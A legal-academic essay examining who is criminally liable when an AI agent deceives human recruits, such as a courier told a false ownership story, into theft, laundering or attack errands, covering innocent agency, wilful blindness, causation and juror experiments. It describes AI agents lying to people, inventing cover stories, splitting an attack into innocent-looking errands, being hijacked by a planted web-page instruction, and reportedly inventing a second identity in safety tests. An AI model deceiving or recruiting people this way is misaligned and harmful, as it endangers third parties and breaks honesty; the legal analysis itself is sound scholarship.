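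The second condition could help someone whom an AI agent has deceived. If the courier had asked the agent who owned the equipment, it would probably have repeated the false story. But he may have had better sources, such as a receptionist or a name on the storeroom door. The judgment also repeats an earlier warning that asking a question and getting a false assurance will not generally clear someone who has real grounds for suspicion, so a suspicious courier should not expect to be safe merely because the agent told him everything was fine.

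The third condition protects people who are just busy. A courier with fifteen collections to make before lunch may not ask about any of them, but laziness or haste is not wilful blindness. Krook suggests that a "don't ask questions" approach might be enough to show that a worker who suspects a crime has a guilty mind. That is right if the worker keeps quiet to avoid finding out, but not if he is hurrying to collect another parcel.

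### Suspicion, gross negligence and strict liability

UK money-laundering law requires less than wilful blindness. Under section 328 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person commits an offence if he takes part in an arrangement which he "knows or suspects" helps someone else to acquire, keep, use or control criminal property. In *Jacob Gross v R* (2024), the Court of Appeal adopted an earlier definition of suspicion, under which the defendant must think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion does not have to be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Lord Scott had used those words in the House of Lords to describe the suspicion needed for blind-eye knowledge, and the Singapore court followed him.

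Gross owned a car-parts business in London. More than £1.6 million from illegal online sales of medicines passed through card-payment accounts he had set up. He said he had believed a respected acquaintance who told him the money came from a lawful herbal supplement. He also admitted sending false invoices to a payment company and spreading the business over several accounts to avoid triggering its money-laundering checks. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge imposed a 21-month suspended sentence. The prosecution had to prove that he knew or suspected the money came from crime, but not that he knew or suspected which crime.

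The recruit most exposed to a money laundering charge is one whom an AI agent asks to receive money and send it on, but the courier could be exposed too. In version A of the storeroom case, where the user wanted the equipment stolen, it becomes stolen property as soon as the courier lifts it. If he suspects this and delivers it anyway, he may be guilty of money laundering even if the prosecution can't prove theft. In version C, where the user wanted a lawful purchase and the courier was honest, nobody has committed theft, so it is doubtful that there is any criminal property to launder. Oddly, then, whether a suspicious courier has laundered anything may depend on what a user he has never met intended. LCCSA's *R v Abdul Rahman Saik* (2006), a solicitors' association's note on a House of Lords decision, explains that suspicion is not enough if the charge is *conspiracy* to launder money.

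Gross negligence matters mainly when somebody dies. Suppose an AI agent hires a handyman to block a vent in a flat, telling him it is disused, and carbon monoxide from a boiler kills the tenant. The handyman meant no harm, but he may still be guilty of manslaughter if the risk of death was serious and obvious and his carelessness was bad enough for a jury to call it criminal. English courts judge that risk by what the defendant knew at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the danger would not have been obvious without the information a proper examination would have given her. The handyman could argue that he did not know the vent was in use, but that argument would be much weaker if he could see the boiler running beside the vent.

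A recruit may be guilty of a strict liability offence even if he was careful. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had a stun gun that they believed was a torch. The Court of Appeal held that they could be guilty of possessing a prohibited weapon without knowing what it was. A courier who carries a stun gun because an AI agent has told him it is a torch would therefore not be an innocent agent for that offence, though his honest mistake might reduce his sentence.

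### The storeroom case with warning signs

In the original storeroom case, the courier accepts 25 pounds for a routine collection, and nothing about the job would necessarily make him suspicious. Suppose instead that the AI agent offers him 400 pounds, asks him to keep the job secret and sends him at two in the morning. These facts are evidence of what the courier believed, not elements of theft, and some are much better evidence than others.

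The fee suggests that the client is paying for something besides driving. Prosecutors made this argument about Adili, who had earned about 18 dollars a day as a trader. But a high fee doesn't show what the courier thought the extra money was for. He may have thought that the job was urgent, or that software was bad at setting prices. He may even have suspected the wrong crime, since a courier who fears that a box contains drugs doesn't necessarily suspect that it belongs to someone else. The Singapore judges criticised the prosecution for suggesting to Adili only that he had reason to suspect "something illegal", when it should have put to him that he actually suspected the particular truth.

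The request for secrecy could be much more damaging, depending on whom the courier is supposed to hide the job from. Many businesses ask contractors not to discuss their clients. But "Don't let the staff see you" makes little sense unless someone at the storeroom would object, and it bears directly on whether the client has a right to the equipment, which is the fact that matters for theft.

The hour of the collection is the weakest of these signs, since many couriers work at night. If a guard opens the door and helps to load the van, a collection at two in the morning is hardly more suspicious than one at noon. The hour would be more suspicious if the building was dark and the AI agent had told the courier to use a back window.

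The courier would need an innocent explanation for the 400 pounds, the instruction to avoid the staff and the dark building all at once, and a jury could reasonably infer that he knew it was theft. It might also convict him if he only thought theft quite likely. An English jury first decides what the defendant genuinely believed and then whether his conduct was dishonest by ordinary standards, and taking goods that are probably stolen could well be dishonest by those standards. But *Atwal* is still a reason not to assume that he was suspicious just because the circumstances were.

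The best evidence is therefore often something the courier did. A text to a friend saying "probably nicked, not asking" would be stronger evidence against him than the fee. Giving his real name at the desk, or asking why a different company's name was on the box, would count in his favour.

### Errands that are lawful one at a time

An AI agent can also keep its recruits ignorant by giving each one only a small task. Krook imagines a user who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and directs it to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the venue of a major sporting event, and buy tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and a person who did only one would have no reason to suspect a bomb.

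Krook calls these workers innocent agents, but that isn't quite right. The woman who buys the backpack is innocent, but she has not carried out an attack, so there is no criminal act of hers to attribute to anyone else. The person who later leaves the bomb at the stadium, believing it is a bag of merchandise, is an innocent agent in the proper sense.

The buyer of the backpack has not performed the conduct element of the attack. She is not an accessory either, because under *Johnson v Youden* she would have to know the essential matters of the offence, and she knows only that someone wants a backpack. Wilful blindness would require her to suspect a specific fact, and nothing about the purchase suggests one.

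A person who does several of the errands knows more of the facts. Somebody who has bought the fertiliser and rented the storage, and is then asked to find out when the stadium will be fullest, may well guess the plan. The law does not convict him for knowing these facts if he never realises what they mean. But a jury will find it easier to believe that he did realise, and once he suspects the truth, he can become wilfully blind by refusing to ask about it.

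A recruit can also be guilty without knowing every detail of the planned crime. In *Maxwell*, a Northern Irish case that the UK Supreme Court discusses in *Jogee*, a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in it intended some kind of violent attack, but not whether they would use guns or a bomb. That was enough to make him an accessory to the bombing. Likewise, a recruit who realises that his errands are leading up to an attack, and carries on in order to help, cannot defend himself by saying he did not know which weapon the attackers would use.

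The errands the recruited person completed in ignorance do not become crimes when he learns the truth, because he lacked the necessary knowledge when he did them. He risks liability for what he does after that. An investigator should therefore date both the errands and the messages, instead of asking in general whether he "knew about the plan".

### How courts have treated deceived recruits

The rules seem fairly generous to a recruit who honestly believed a false story. The practical difficulty is that the court has to believe him, often when the person who deceived him is beyond its reach.

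In February 2017, two women wiped the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, said that men had hired them to play pranks for a video show and that they had thought the liquid was harmless. Malaysian prosecutors charged both with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. The prosecutors argued that the women had known the liquid was poison, partly because both had hurried off to wash their hands. Four North Koreans facing the same charge had left Malaysia on the day of the killing.

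In August 2018 the trial judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough to require a defence from both women. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and she went home. They kept the murder charge against Huong until April, when she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, and she left prison in May. No court ever decided whether either woman was an innocent agent. Their accounts were almost identical but their results were not, so it would be unwise to read much legal principle into the outcome. (Even a prankster who wipes something harmless on a stranger's face may be guilty of a minor assault, which makes her at best partly innocent.)

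The alleged recruits fared much worse in the Crimean Bridge case. In October 2022 a truck blew up on the bridge between Russia and Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine, killing the driver and four other people. The explosives were inside rolls of plastic film, and according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Jails 8 for Life Over Crimean Bridge Explosion After Secretive Trial*, the driver had accepted the load through a private online freight exchange. Oleg Antipov, a logistics businessman, had posted the order.

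Russia prosecuted Antipov and seven other men, including a farmer, the owners of a warehouse and a man who provided phone services. All eight denied guilt. *Eight defendants in the case of the Crimean Bridge bombing* (2025), a statement by the Russian human-rights group Political Prisoners. Memorial, reports that those who had handled the cargo said they were doing their usual jobs and did not know what was in it. After the explosion, the defendants had gone to the security service themselves to explain what they knew. In November 2025 a military court sentenced all eight to life in prison.

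Vasyl Malyuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, had publicly supported their account. He admitted in 2023 that his service was responsible for the bombing and had used unsuspecting "Russian smugglers", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian court sentences eight men to life imprisonment* (2025). A court might reasonably discount this statement because an enemy official has reasons to protect anyone who knowingly helped him. The word "smugglers" may also imply that some of the men knew about a lesser offence. But neither point proves that they knew about a bomb.

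Novaya Gazeta Europe's opinion piece *Pounds of flesh* (2025) argues that the court convicted everyone in the logistics chain simply because the bridge had blown up, although Russian law requires direct intent for terrorism. Because the trial was secret, outsiders cannot fully test the evidence of what the defendants knew. Strikingly, though, the Russian investigators accept that the truck's driver knew nothing. Мамонова's (2026) report for Russian state media, *Осужденные за теракт на Крымском мосту обжалуют приговор в Верховном суде России*, repeats that finding. It adds that a military appeal court upheld the sentences in September 2026, that the men owe more than 7 billion roubles in damages, and that all eight plan to appeal to Russia's Supreme Court.

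*Adili* is a better guide than a wartime trial in a secret court to what would happen to a courier in London or Sydney, but it is only partly reassuring. The Singapore judges applied the law carefully and freed him, but only seven and a half years after his arrest and two years after a judge had sentenced him to death. The friends who gave him the suitcase had left him at the airport in Lagos. Gross's acquaintance never came before a court either. In each of these cases, the person before the court had plainly done the physical or financial work, and the person who could best confirm or contradict his story was absent.

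The courier in the storeroom case may have even more trouble showing that he was deceived, because in version C there is no human deceiver for the police to look for. They may find it easier to believe that he stole the equipment than that software invented a client's claim to it. But an AI agent's log may contain the lies it told, a written record that a human organiser rarely keeps. If someone preserves the log, it could be the courier's best evidence.

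## Deciding what the AI agent is: tool, innocent agent or independent cause

Suppose the courier in the storeroom case honestly believed that the equipment belonged to the user. He is not a thief, so the prosecutor has to look for whoever used him. The AI agent recruited him, but a court cannot convict it. The court still has to classify the agent, because the classification could determine whether the courier's act counts as the user's.

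If the AI agent is a tool, the user acted through the courier alone. If it is an innocent agent, the user acted through two blameless intermediaries, the AI agent and the courier. If its choice of method is an independent cause, that choice breaks the causal link between the user and the theft, and he may go free even in version A, where he wanted the equipment stolen.

### A tool

A person who uses a machine to commit an offence commits it himself. Peter, who programmed a drone to take Violet's wallet, can be convicted of theft without any special rule. If the AI agent is a machine like the drone, its message to the courier is the user's, just as a printed letter comes from the sender and not the printer. The courier is then the only intermediary, and the innocent-agent rule applies to him as it did to the postman with the letter bomb.

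In version A, this makes the user the perpetrator. In version C, where he wanted a lawful purchase, he is more like a man whose drone malfunctions and carries off a stranger's wallet. He may have been careless but was not dishonest, so he did not commit theft. In version B, he suspected that the AI agent might obtain the equipment this way, and calling the software a tool doesn't settle whether that suspicion is enough.

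The obvious objection is that an AI agent, unlike a drone following its program, works out for itself what to do. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. To collect material, the system creates several further AI agents, which copy large amounts of protected data that the user never mentioned. Mukherjee and Chang think the law has categories for simple tools under a person's control and for independent persons, but that modern AI fits neither.

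However, I don't think a tool has to be predictable, and the older law never required it. Someone who sets fire to a warehouse or sets a dog on his neighbour commits the offence he intended, even though he doesn't control which beam burns first or where the dog bites. An unpredictable method may create real doubt about what a user wanted or foresaw, but that doubt concerns the user's fault and is no reason to treat the software as a person.

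### An innocent agent

The best-known attempt to fit AI into the innocent-agent rule is *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), an article by the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy that also appeared in Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). It proposes three models of liability. The first, "perpetration-via-another", treats the AI system as an innocent agent and the human who uses it as the perpetrator. The second covers offences that are a natural and probable consequence of the system's operation. Under the third, the system itself would be criminally liable.

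Hallevy starts from the ordinary rule that criminal liability requires both an act and the necessary state of mind. A spider can move, but its bite is not a crime because it can't have a guilty mind. A parrot can repeat an insult without meeting the mental requirement for defamation. Hallevy's first model likewise treats an AI system as a machine and never a person, because it has no human attributes.

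Other writers have adopted the comparison. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales barristers' journal *Bar News*, compares Hallevy's model with the Australian common law, where an innocent agent might be a young child whom the accused induced to do the act, or an airline that carried his drugs. Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, also compare AI to an innocent agent, though they focus mainly on harms for which nobody can identify a human criminal behind the AI.

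In the storeroom case, Hallevy's first model puts two innocent agents between the user and the equipment. The innocent-agent rule can still apply with two agents, as the 1665 poisoning case with the two daughters shows, and the user in version A would be the perpetrator here too.

Explaining why the AI agent is innocent is harder. A human intermediary is innocent for a particular reason, such as ignorance, and a court can check whether that reason is true. Suppose the AI agent's log in version A contains the line "the equipment belongs to someone else, so the courier needs a cover story". A human intermediary who wrote that would be guilty of a crime, and the user would normally be his accessory. If the AI agent were innocent only because it was ignorant, this line would end its innocence. The user would then be acquitted, because he would no longer be acting through an innocent agent and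 could not be an accessory to software, which commits no crime.

Hallevy's model avoids this absurdity because it bases the AI agent's innocence on its being a machine, regardless of what it has recorded. The closest human comparison is the nurse's five-year-old son in *Michael*, who was too young to be guilty whatever he knew. But he was a person, and would have become responsible for his acts in time. If software is innocent only in the sense that a drone is, calling it an innocent agent adds very little to calling it a tool.

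### "Through another person"

The choice of label could still matter where a statute refers to persons. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers someone who commits a crime "as an individual, jointly with another or through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. International lawyers use the term "indirect perpetration" for committing a crime through another person, and some have suggested that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon commits a crime "through" the weapon.

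Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, disagrees. He argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, unlike an innocent human intermediary, who is a person used like one. Because the system is not "another person", at least not yet, the human who uses it is a direct perpetrator. This is consistent with the law of armed conflict, which classes even the most advanced autonomous weapons as means of warfare. Coco's reading seems right to me, since the drafters wrote "person" and the phrase about criminal responsibility does not extend that word to machines. But he concedes that the distinction makes little practical difference, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

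Coco's main example is a cyberwarfare specialist who tampers with the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it misidentifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets. The enemy forces deploy the system without knowing about the tampering, and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. If corrupting the data counts as an "attack", Coco would treat the specialist as if he had fired the weapon himself. He acknowledges that another scholar, Marco Sassòli, would class this as indirect perpetration. Sassòli's view has some merit, because the example involves deceived humans as well as corrupted software, and those humans chose to deploy the weapon.

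In that example the AI system is the last link before the harm. When an AI agent recruits someone, a human performs the final act. Suppose a user in a war zone tells an AI agent to destroy a hospital, and the agent hires a driver to deliver a crate of "medical supplies" containing a bomb. The driver is undoubtedly another person. If the user intended the attack, he committed it through the driver, which fits the words of Article 25(3)(a). The prosecutor would not need to settle what the software is or whether the driver was innocent.

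Coco also discusses a case in which the humans at the end of the chain are guilty. A software engineer designs a social media algorithm to spread posts that incite violence against an ethnic minority, and mobs attack members of that minority. Coco would consider holding the engineer liable for instigation, a form of accessory liability that requires someone else to commit or at least attempt a crime. An honest driver recruited by a user's AI agent commits no crime, so the user cannot be liable for instigation, and the doctrine designed for that situation is indirect perpetration.

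The ICC's general rule still requires intent and knowledge, and Coco notes that recklessness is not enough unless the definition of the particular crime allows it. A user who merely suspected that his AI agent might send a bomb would often escape conviction at the ICC, even if the driver was clearly "another person".

### Control over the act in German law

The idea of a perpetrator behind the scenes draws heavily on German law, which calls him the *Hintermann*, or man in the background. Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence himself or through another. German lawyers read "another" as another human being, and regard someone who uses a machine or a trained animal as committing the offence himself. As under the Rome Statute, the courier can therefore be "another", but the AI agent is not.

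The section doesn't explain when a person acts through someone else and when he merely encourages him. The German scholar Claus Roxin gave the most influential answer in a 1963 book. Roxin held that the perpetrator is the central figure in the events, the one who has control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). A person who does the deed with his own hands controls it directly. A person in the background can control it by controlling the will of whoever does the deed, for instance through threats or by exploiting a mistake. When he exploits a mistake, the person in the background has control through superior knowledge, because he understands what is happening and the other person does not.

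In a 1983 German case, for example, a man persuaded a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she could leave her body and wake up in a new one. On his instructions, she got into a bath and dropped a switched-on hairdryer into the water. She survived, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction for attempted murder. The woman performed the act herself, but only he understood that it would end her life rather than move her to a new body.

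The theory is easy to apply to the storeroom case if the user in version A read the cover story and approved it. He knew that the equipment belonged to a stranger and that the courier believed otherwise, and he exploited the courier's mistake. The theory is harder to apply if he only typed "get me that equipment, I don't care how" and went to bed, and the AI agent then found the storeroom, chose the courier and invented the story. In that case the plan exists only in the agent's log, and the user may not know that there is a courier.

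Control depends on knowing what makes the act a crime. If it depended on knowing the plan in detail, only the AI agent would have control, and the AI agent cannot be a perpetrator. The man in the Sirius case controlled the woman because he knew that she would die. Similarly, the sleeping user knows that the owner has not agreed to part with the equipment, but the courier doesn't.

This argument isn't conclusive. The man in the Sirius case knew whom he was deceiving and directed her by telephone as she tried to follow his instructions. It is odd to say that the user controls the will of a courier he has never heard of. A court might do better to treat the AI agent and the courier together as a process that the user set in motion, and then ask whether events departed too far from what he had in mind. Roxin was thinking about humans who deceive other humans, and his theory gives no clear answer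 when the deceiver is software and the human behind it is asleep.

In version C, the user and the courier both think the transaction is honest. Even if the log records that the equipment belongs to a stranger, no human has read it, so nobody has the superior knowledge that indirect perpetration requires.

The theory is more useful if an outsider has hijacked the AI agent by planting an instruction on a web page. The thief who planted it knows that the owner has not agreed, while the user and the courier are both mistaken. Only the thief could be said to control the act, although his only connection to the other two is a few lines of hidden text. A prosecutor who looks for the person who knew what the courier didn't will at least be looking for the thief.

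### An independent cause

A defence lawyer in version A might instead argue that her client wanted the equipment but never told the AI agent to trick anybody. The agent could have replied that the equipment wasn't for sale. But it decided to deceive a courier, she would say, and that decision was a new cause for which her client is not responsible.

This argument is based on *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug supplier had not caused a user's death because the user had made an informed choice to inject himself. But that choice relieved the supplier of responsibility for the death because an adult human being had made it, and the judges' reasoning does not cover the output of a machine.

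A court could extend the rule to sophisticated software, but the results would be perverse. When one person's free choice breaks the causal link between another person and a crime, there is usually still somebody to convict, such as Peter when Alice pays him to take Violet's wallet. If an AI agent's choice broke that link for the user, there would be no thief, and so no theft to which the user could be an accessory. Coco similarly argues that if a fully autonomous system performs all the conduct of an international crime, there is no crime for anyone to have aided. The user in version A would not be guilty of theft as either a perpetrator or an accessory, even though he wanted a theft, arranged for it and received the goods. He would also improve his defence by giving the agent vaguer instructions.

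The AI agent's output might still break the chain of causation, as a freak natural event can. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1999), a company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, and an unknown person opened it, letting the diesel run into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. It distinguished ordinary events, which leave the chain intact even if nobody foresaw them in the particular case, from extraordinary ones, which break it. In *Kennedy* the Lords confined that decision to strict liability for pollution, so it is not a general test of causation, though it is still useful for thinking about events that are not free human choices.

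Suppose a company tells an AI agent to have a diesel tank emptied. The AI agent hires a contractor and falsely assures him that the nearby drain leads to a treatment plant, and the diesel reaches a river. The company might argue that the lie was extraordinary. That argument would have been more plausible a few years ago, before an AI agent lied repeatedly to real outsiders during the AI Security Institute's tests. But those were hacking tests, which are weak evidence of how often an AI agent would lie to a drainage contractor, so the court would need evidence about similar AI agents in ordinary use.

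Surprise at how a result came about is a much weaker defence for someone who intended that result. The mother in *Michael* can hardly have expected the nurse's small son to give the baby the laudanum, but she was still guilty of murder. The same applies to a user who wants equipment stolen and gets it stolen, but through a courier his AI agent chose rather than the forged delivery order he expected.

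### How people divide causation and blame

Jurors may not share this view of causation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how people in Britain and the United States judge who caused a harm. In the first, 50 participants read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system hacks hundreds of bank accounts on its own initiative. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's role in causing the losses at 80 on average and Brown's at 42. The average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

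The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people each read one of three versions of the story, with these average scores:

| What happened in the story | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

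People evidently treat an AI system's choice of method as important. The user's scores fell steeply when the AI had chosen the crime, but hardly changed further when it had also chosen the goal. The first row could help a prosecutor in version A if the user's prompt asked for a theft. However, none of the stories involved a user who secretly wanted a crime but left the method open, as a careful criminal would.

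Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI told a human to make money by hacking the bank and the human did it. Participants gave the human 83 for causation and the AI 57, and their blame scores were similar. When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the AI's causation score was below 30. These results are the closest to a case of recruitment, but the human in the story knew that he was robbing a bank, so we can't infer from them how jurors would judge a courier who believed a false story. The results suggest that if jurors disbelieve the courier, the AI agent's involvement won't do much to protect him.

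The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one story, the company found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other it skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores, especially where he had asked only for money, but barely affected the AI's. Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people remain willing to hold humans responsible for what autonomous systems do. But the developer had done something wrong in both stories, so the experiment doesn't show that people would blame a careful one. Even if a jury were willing to blame someone, the prosecution would still have to prove the fault element.

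The last experiment may be the most useful to defence lawyers. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his causation score was 25, compared with 51 when a different group read about a single AI system. His blame score was 28 instead of 50, although he had done the same thing in both stories. In the storeroom case, a lawyer might therefore make her client seem less responsible, without disputing the facts, by referring to a planning model, a messaging tool and a payment tool instead of "the AI agent".

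The participants answered alone after reading a few paragraphs, and no judge had explained the law to them. Real jurors hear evidence and discuss it, so the differences might shrink in court. Still, a judge would be wise to tell the jury that a defendant's guilt cannot pass to software, and that the number of components makes no difference.

### The AI agent's features as evidence about people

Even if the AI agent is legally only a tool, how it works may reveal something about the people who made, configured or used it. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose Operational Agency, under which a court would examine an AI system's observable features after harm has occurred and use them as evidence of human fault. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the system to the people behind it, whereas corporate personhood can hide the people behind a company.

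A court would look at three features:

- The system's goal-directedness is evidence of intent. If a developer rewarded a system during training for getting round copyright protections, that suggests he wanted it to infringe copyright. A broad goal such as maximising engagement "at all costs" points more towards recklessness or negligence.
- Its predictive processing is evidence of what people could foresee. The court would look for risk scores, logged warnings and similar signs that the system had identified the danger.
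- Its safety architecture is evidence of care. Relevant facts include whether the developer tested the system against deliberate attacks, and whether a human had to approve risky steps.

Mukherjee and Chang would then draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and weight each connection according to this evidence. If a user tricks a well-protected system into causing harm, they would place the fault mainly on the user. If an innocent request leads to harm because the safeguards were known to be weak, they would place it on the developer. If nobody could reasonably have predicted the behaviour, and poor safeguards did not enable it, they would find no one at fault.

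In the storeroom case, this would lead an investigator to ask whether the deployer had told the AI agent to obtain goods as cheaply as possible, whether the AI agent had flagged the ownership of the equipment as doubtful, and whether it could pay a stranger without anyone's approval. The answers could matter a great deal to a case against the deployer. They would be less useful for judging the user, who probably designed none of these features and whose wishes appear mainly in his own prompts and replies.

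The method is also harder to apply in criminal law than Mukherjee and Chang suggest. Their five case studies include a self-driving car accident, discriminatory hiring and rent-setting software, but no criminal prosecution. They would hold a developer to have "constructive knowledge" of any risk that his own system identified, meaning that the law would treat him as knowing about it whether or not he did. This may be reasonable in a negligence claim, but theft requires actual dishonesty, and under *Atwal v Massey* even handling stolen goods requires more than proof that the defendant ought to have known they were stolen. Ignoring a machine's warnings can sometimes amount to wilful blindness, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest. But a warning in a log that a manager never opened does not prove that he suspected anything. The prosecution would have to show that he had some idea of what the log contained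 and chose not to look.

The inference from a system's goals to its maker's intentions is weaker still. It works for a reward that somebody deliberately wrote, but an AI agent does much that nobody specified. Nobody at the AI Security Institute told Mythos 5 to invent a second identity to vouch for the first. Mukherjee and Chang accept that such new behaviour may be hard to trace to any design choice.

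Gervais and Nay (2026) go further in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it and even invent it for practical purposes. They are partly right, since a jury can only infer what a defendant intended from what he said and did. But inferring a user's intention from evidence about him is different from finding something like an intention in the software and assigning it to him. In version C, the AI agent's log might show a methodical plan to take a stranger's property by deception, even though the user was only trying to buy something. If a court attributed that plan to him, it would convict him of theft.

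## Attributing the act to a person who intended the crime

In version A of the storeroom case, the user knows that the equipment belongs to a stranger and wants it stolen, so nobody needs to look for an intention in the software. But he did not perform the conduct element of theft himself. He typed "get me that equipment, I don't care how" and went to bed, and a courier he had never heard of carried the equipment out of the storeroom. A court can convict him as the perpetrator only by treating the courier's act as his.

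Every version of the innocent-agent rule allows a court to attribute the act to a person who intended the crime. But the wordings differ, and their drafters were thinking mainly of people who use other people to commit crimes.

### Four versions of the rule

Australia's federal version is section 11.3 of the Criminal Code. It treats a defendant as having committed an offence if he has the fault element that goes with each physical element of the offence, and he procures conduct of another person that would have been an offence if he had engaged in it himself. "Physical element" is the Code's name for a part of the conduct element. The section's heading used to be "Innocent agency", but it is "Commission by proxy" in the text published by the Commonwealth of Australia (2024).

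The American federal version is section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code. It punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person performed it directly. According to the official notes in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), the section, which dates from 1948, removes doubt about the liability of someone who sets a crime in motion but leaves an essential part of it to an "innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress added "willfully" in 1951.

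Both provisions apply only to federal offences, and theft from an ordinary storeroom is usually a state offence. To apply them to version A, we have to suppose that a federal agency owns the equipment.

The third version is section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, which makes a person accountable for someone else's conduct if he has the culpability the offence requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". "Irresponsible" here describes someone who is not legally responsible, such as a small child or an insane person.

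In England, the innocent-agent rule exists only in common law. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) gives an example very close to the storeroom case. D asks P to collect an item from V's house and bring it to D, falsely saying that V has consented. P fetches the item but is not guilty of burglary, because P believes D.

The Commission's draft clause, which was meant to replace the common-law rule, requires more than an innocent P. D must intend to cause a person to commit the conduct element, cause P to commit it, and himself have the fault that the offence requires. The clause is not law. According to the Law Commission's project web page, *Assisting and Encouraging Crime/ Participating in Crime*, the government accepted the recommendations but will not implement them. The clause is still useful because the Commission worked through many awkward cases that English judges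 have never had to decide.

### Applying the rule to version A

The Australian wording is the easiest to apply because it puts the user in the courier's place, with the user's own knowledge and wishes. The user walks into the storeroom and takes away equipment that he knows is a stranger's, meaning never to give it back. That is theft, so the courier's conduct would have been an offence if the user had engaged in it.

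The user also has the fault that theft requires. The physical elements of theft are that someone takes property and that it belongs to another person. The user intended the taking, knew the property was someone else's, was dishonest, and meant to deprive the owner permanently. The courier believed something else, but his beliefs determine only his own guilt.

That leaves procuring, which the Attorney-General's Department defines as intentionally causing the other person's conduct. The courier went to the storeroom because the AI agent paid him and told him a false story, and the AI agent did so because the user had instructed it to get the equipment. Without that instruction, the courier would have spent the evening on other deliveries.

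A defence lawyer might object that her client was asleep when the courier took the equipment, and so intended nothing in particular at the time. This is one of Alldridge's objections to calling Fagin a thief. He adds that if a court looks instead at what Fagin contemplated when he sent the boys out, it is asking the same question that courts ask about accessories. The draft English clause avoids this difficulty by requiring D's state of mind to be such that, if he were to commit the conduct element himself, he would do it with the necessary fault. A man who orders a theft and goes to bed still meets that requirement while he sleeps, because he still wants the equipment and could cancel the order if he changed his mind.

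English prosecutors may have a simpler option if the equipment reaches the user. Under the Theft Act 1968, a person who has come by property without stealing it can still steal it later by keeping it as if he owned it. So if the user wakes up, finds the equipment on his doorstep and dishonestly keeps it, he commits theft himself. The innocent-agent rule matters most when he never receives the equipment, perhaps because the police stop the courier or the AI agent sends it straight to a buyer.

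Causation is harder to prove if the user forms the intention partway through the task. Suppose he initially wanted to buy equipment lawfully. The AI agent then reports that it has found the equipment in a stranger's storeroom and can have a courier take it, and the user replies "go ahead". He now has the fault required for theft, but he may not have caused the taking.

The Law Commission gives two examples. In the first, a father finds his nine-year-old son attacking a smaller child and urges him to intensify the attack. The Commission would hold the father liable through the innocent-agent rule. In the second, the son says he has decided to attack the child, and the father urges him to go ahead. Here the father has only encouraged the assault, because his son was going to commit it anyway.

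In the storeroom case, the answer therefore depends on whether the AI agent was waiting for the user's approval before hiring the courier. If it was, "go ahead" caused the theft. If it was only reporting what it was about to do, the reply may have made no difference. The user would be just as blameworthy, but the prosecutor would need another basis for convicting him, such as his decision to keep the equipment.

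### Combining what the user and the recruit did

The courier in version A performs the whole conduct element of theft, but in other cases the user performs part of the conduct. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a fraudster posts a false order for goods to a supplier, then sends a dupe to collect them. The fraudster deceives the supplier and the dupe collects the goods, so neither performs the whole offence of obtaining property by deception. Section 11.3 allows a court to combine their conduct, because it covers the conduct of the person procured "whether or not together with conduct of the procurer".

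The American versions have the same effect. The notes to section 2(b) refer to causing an "indispensable element" of the offence, which need not be the whole of it, and the Model Penal Code provides that a person can commit an offence by his own conduct, by conduct for which he is accountable, or by both. An English court reached a similar result in *R v Butt* (1884), which Alldridge mentions. Butt gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who innocently entered it in the books, and the court convicted Butt of falsifying the accounts as the principal offender.

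Suppose the storeroom has an attendant who releases goods only on a written order. If the user forges the order and the AI agent only finds a courier to present it, the case is the same as the Australian example. But if the AI agent also writes the false order, neither human has deceived the attendant. Section 11.3 combines the procurer's conduct with that of another person, and the AI agent is neither the procurer nor a person.

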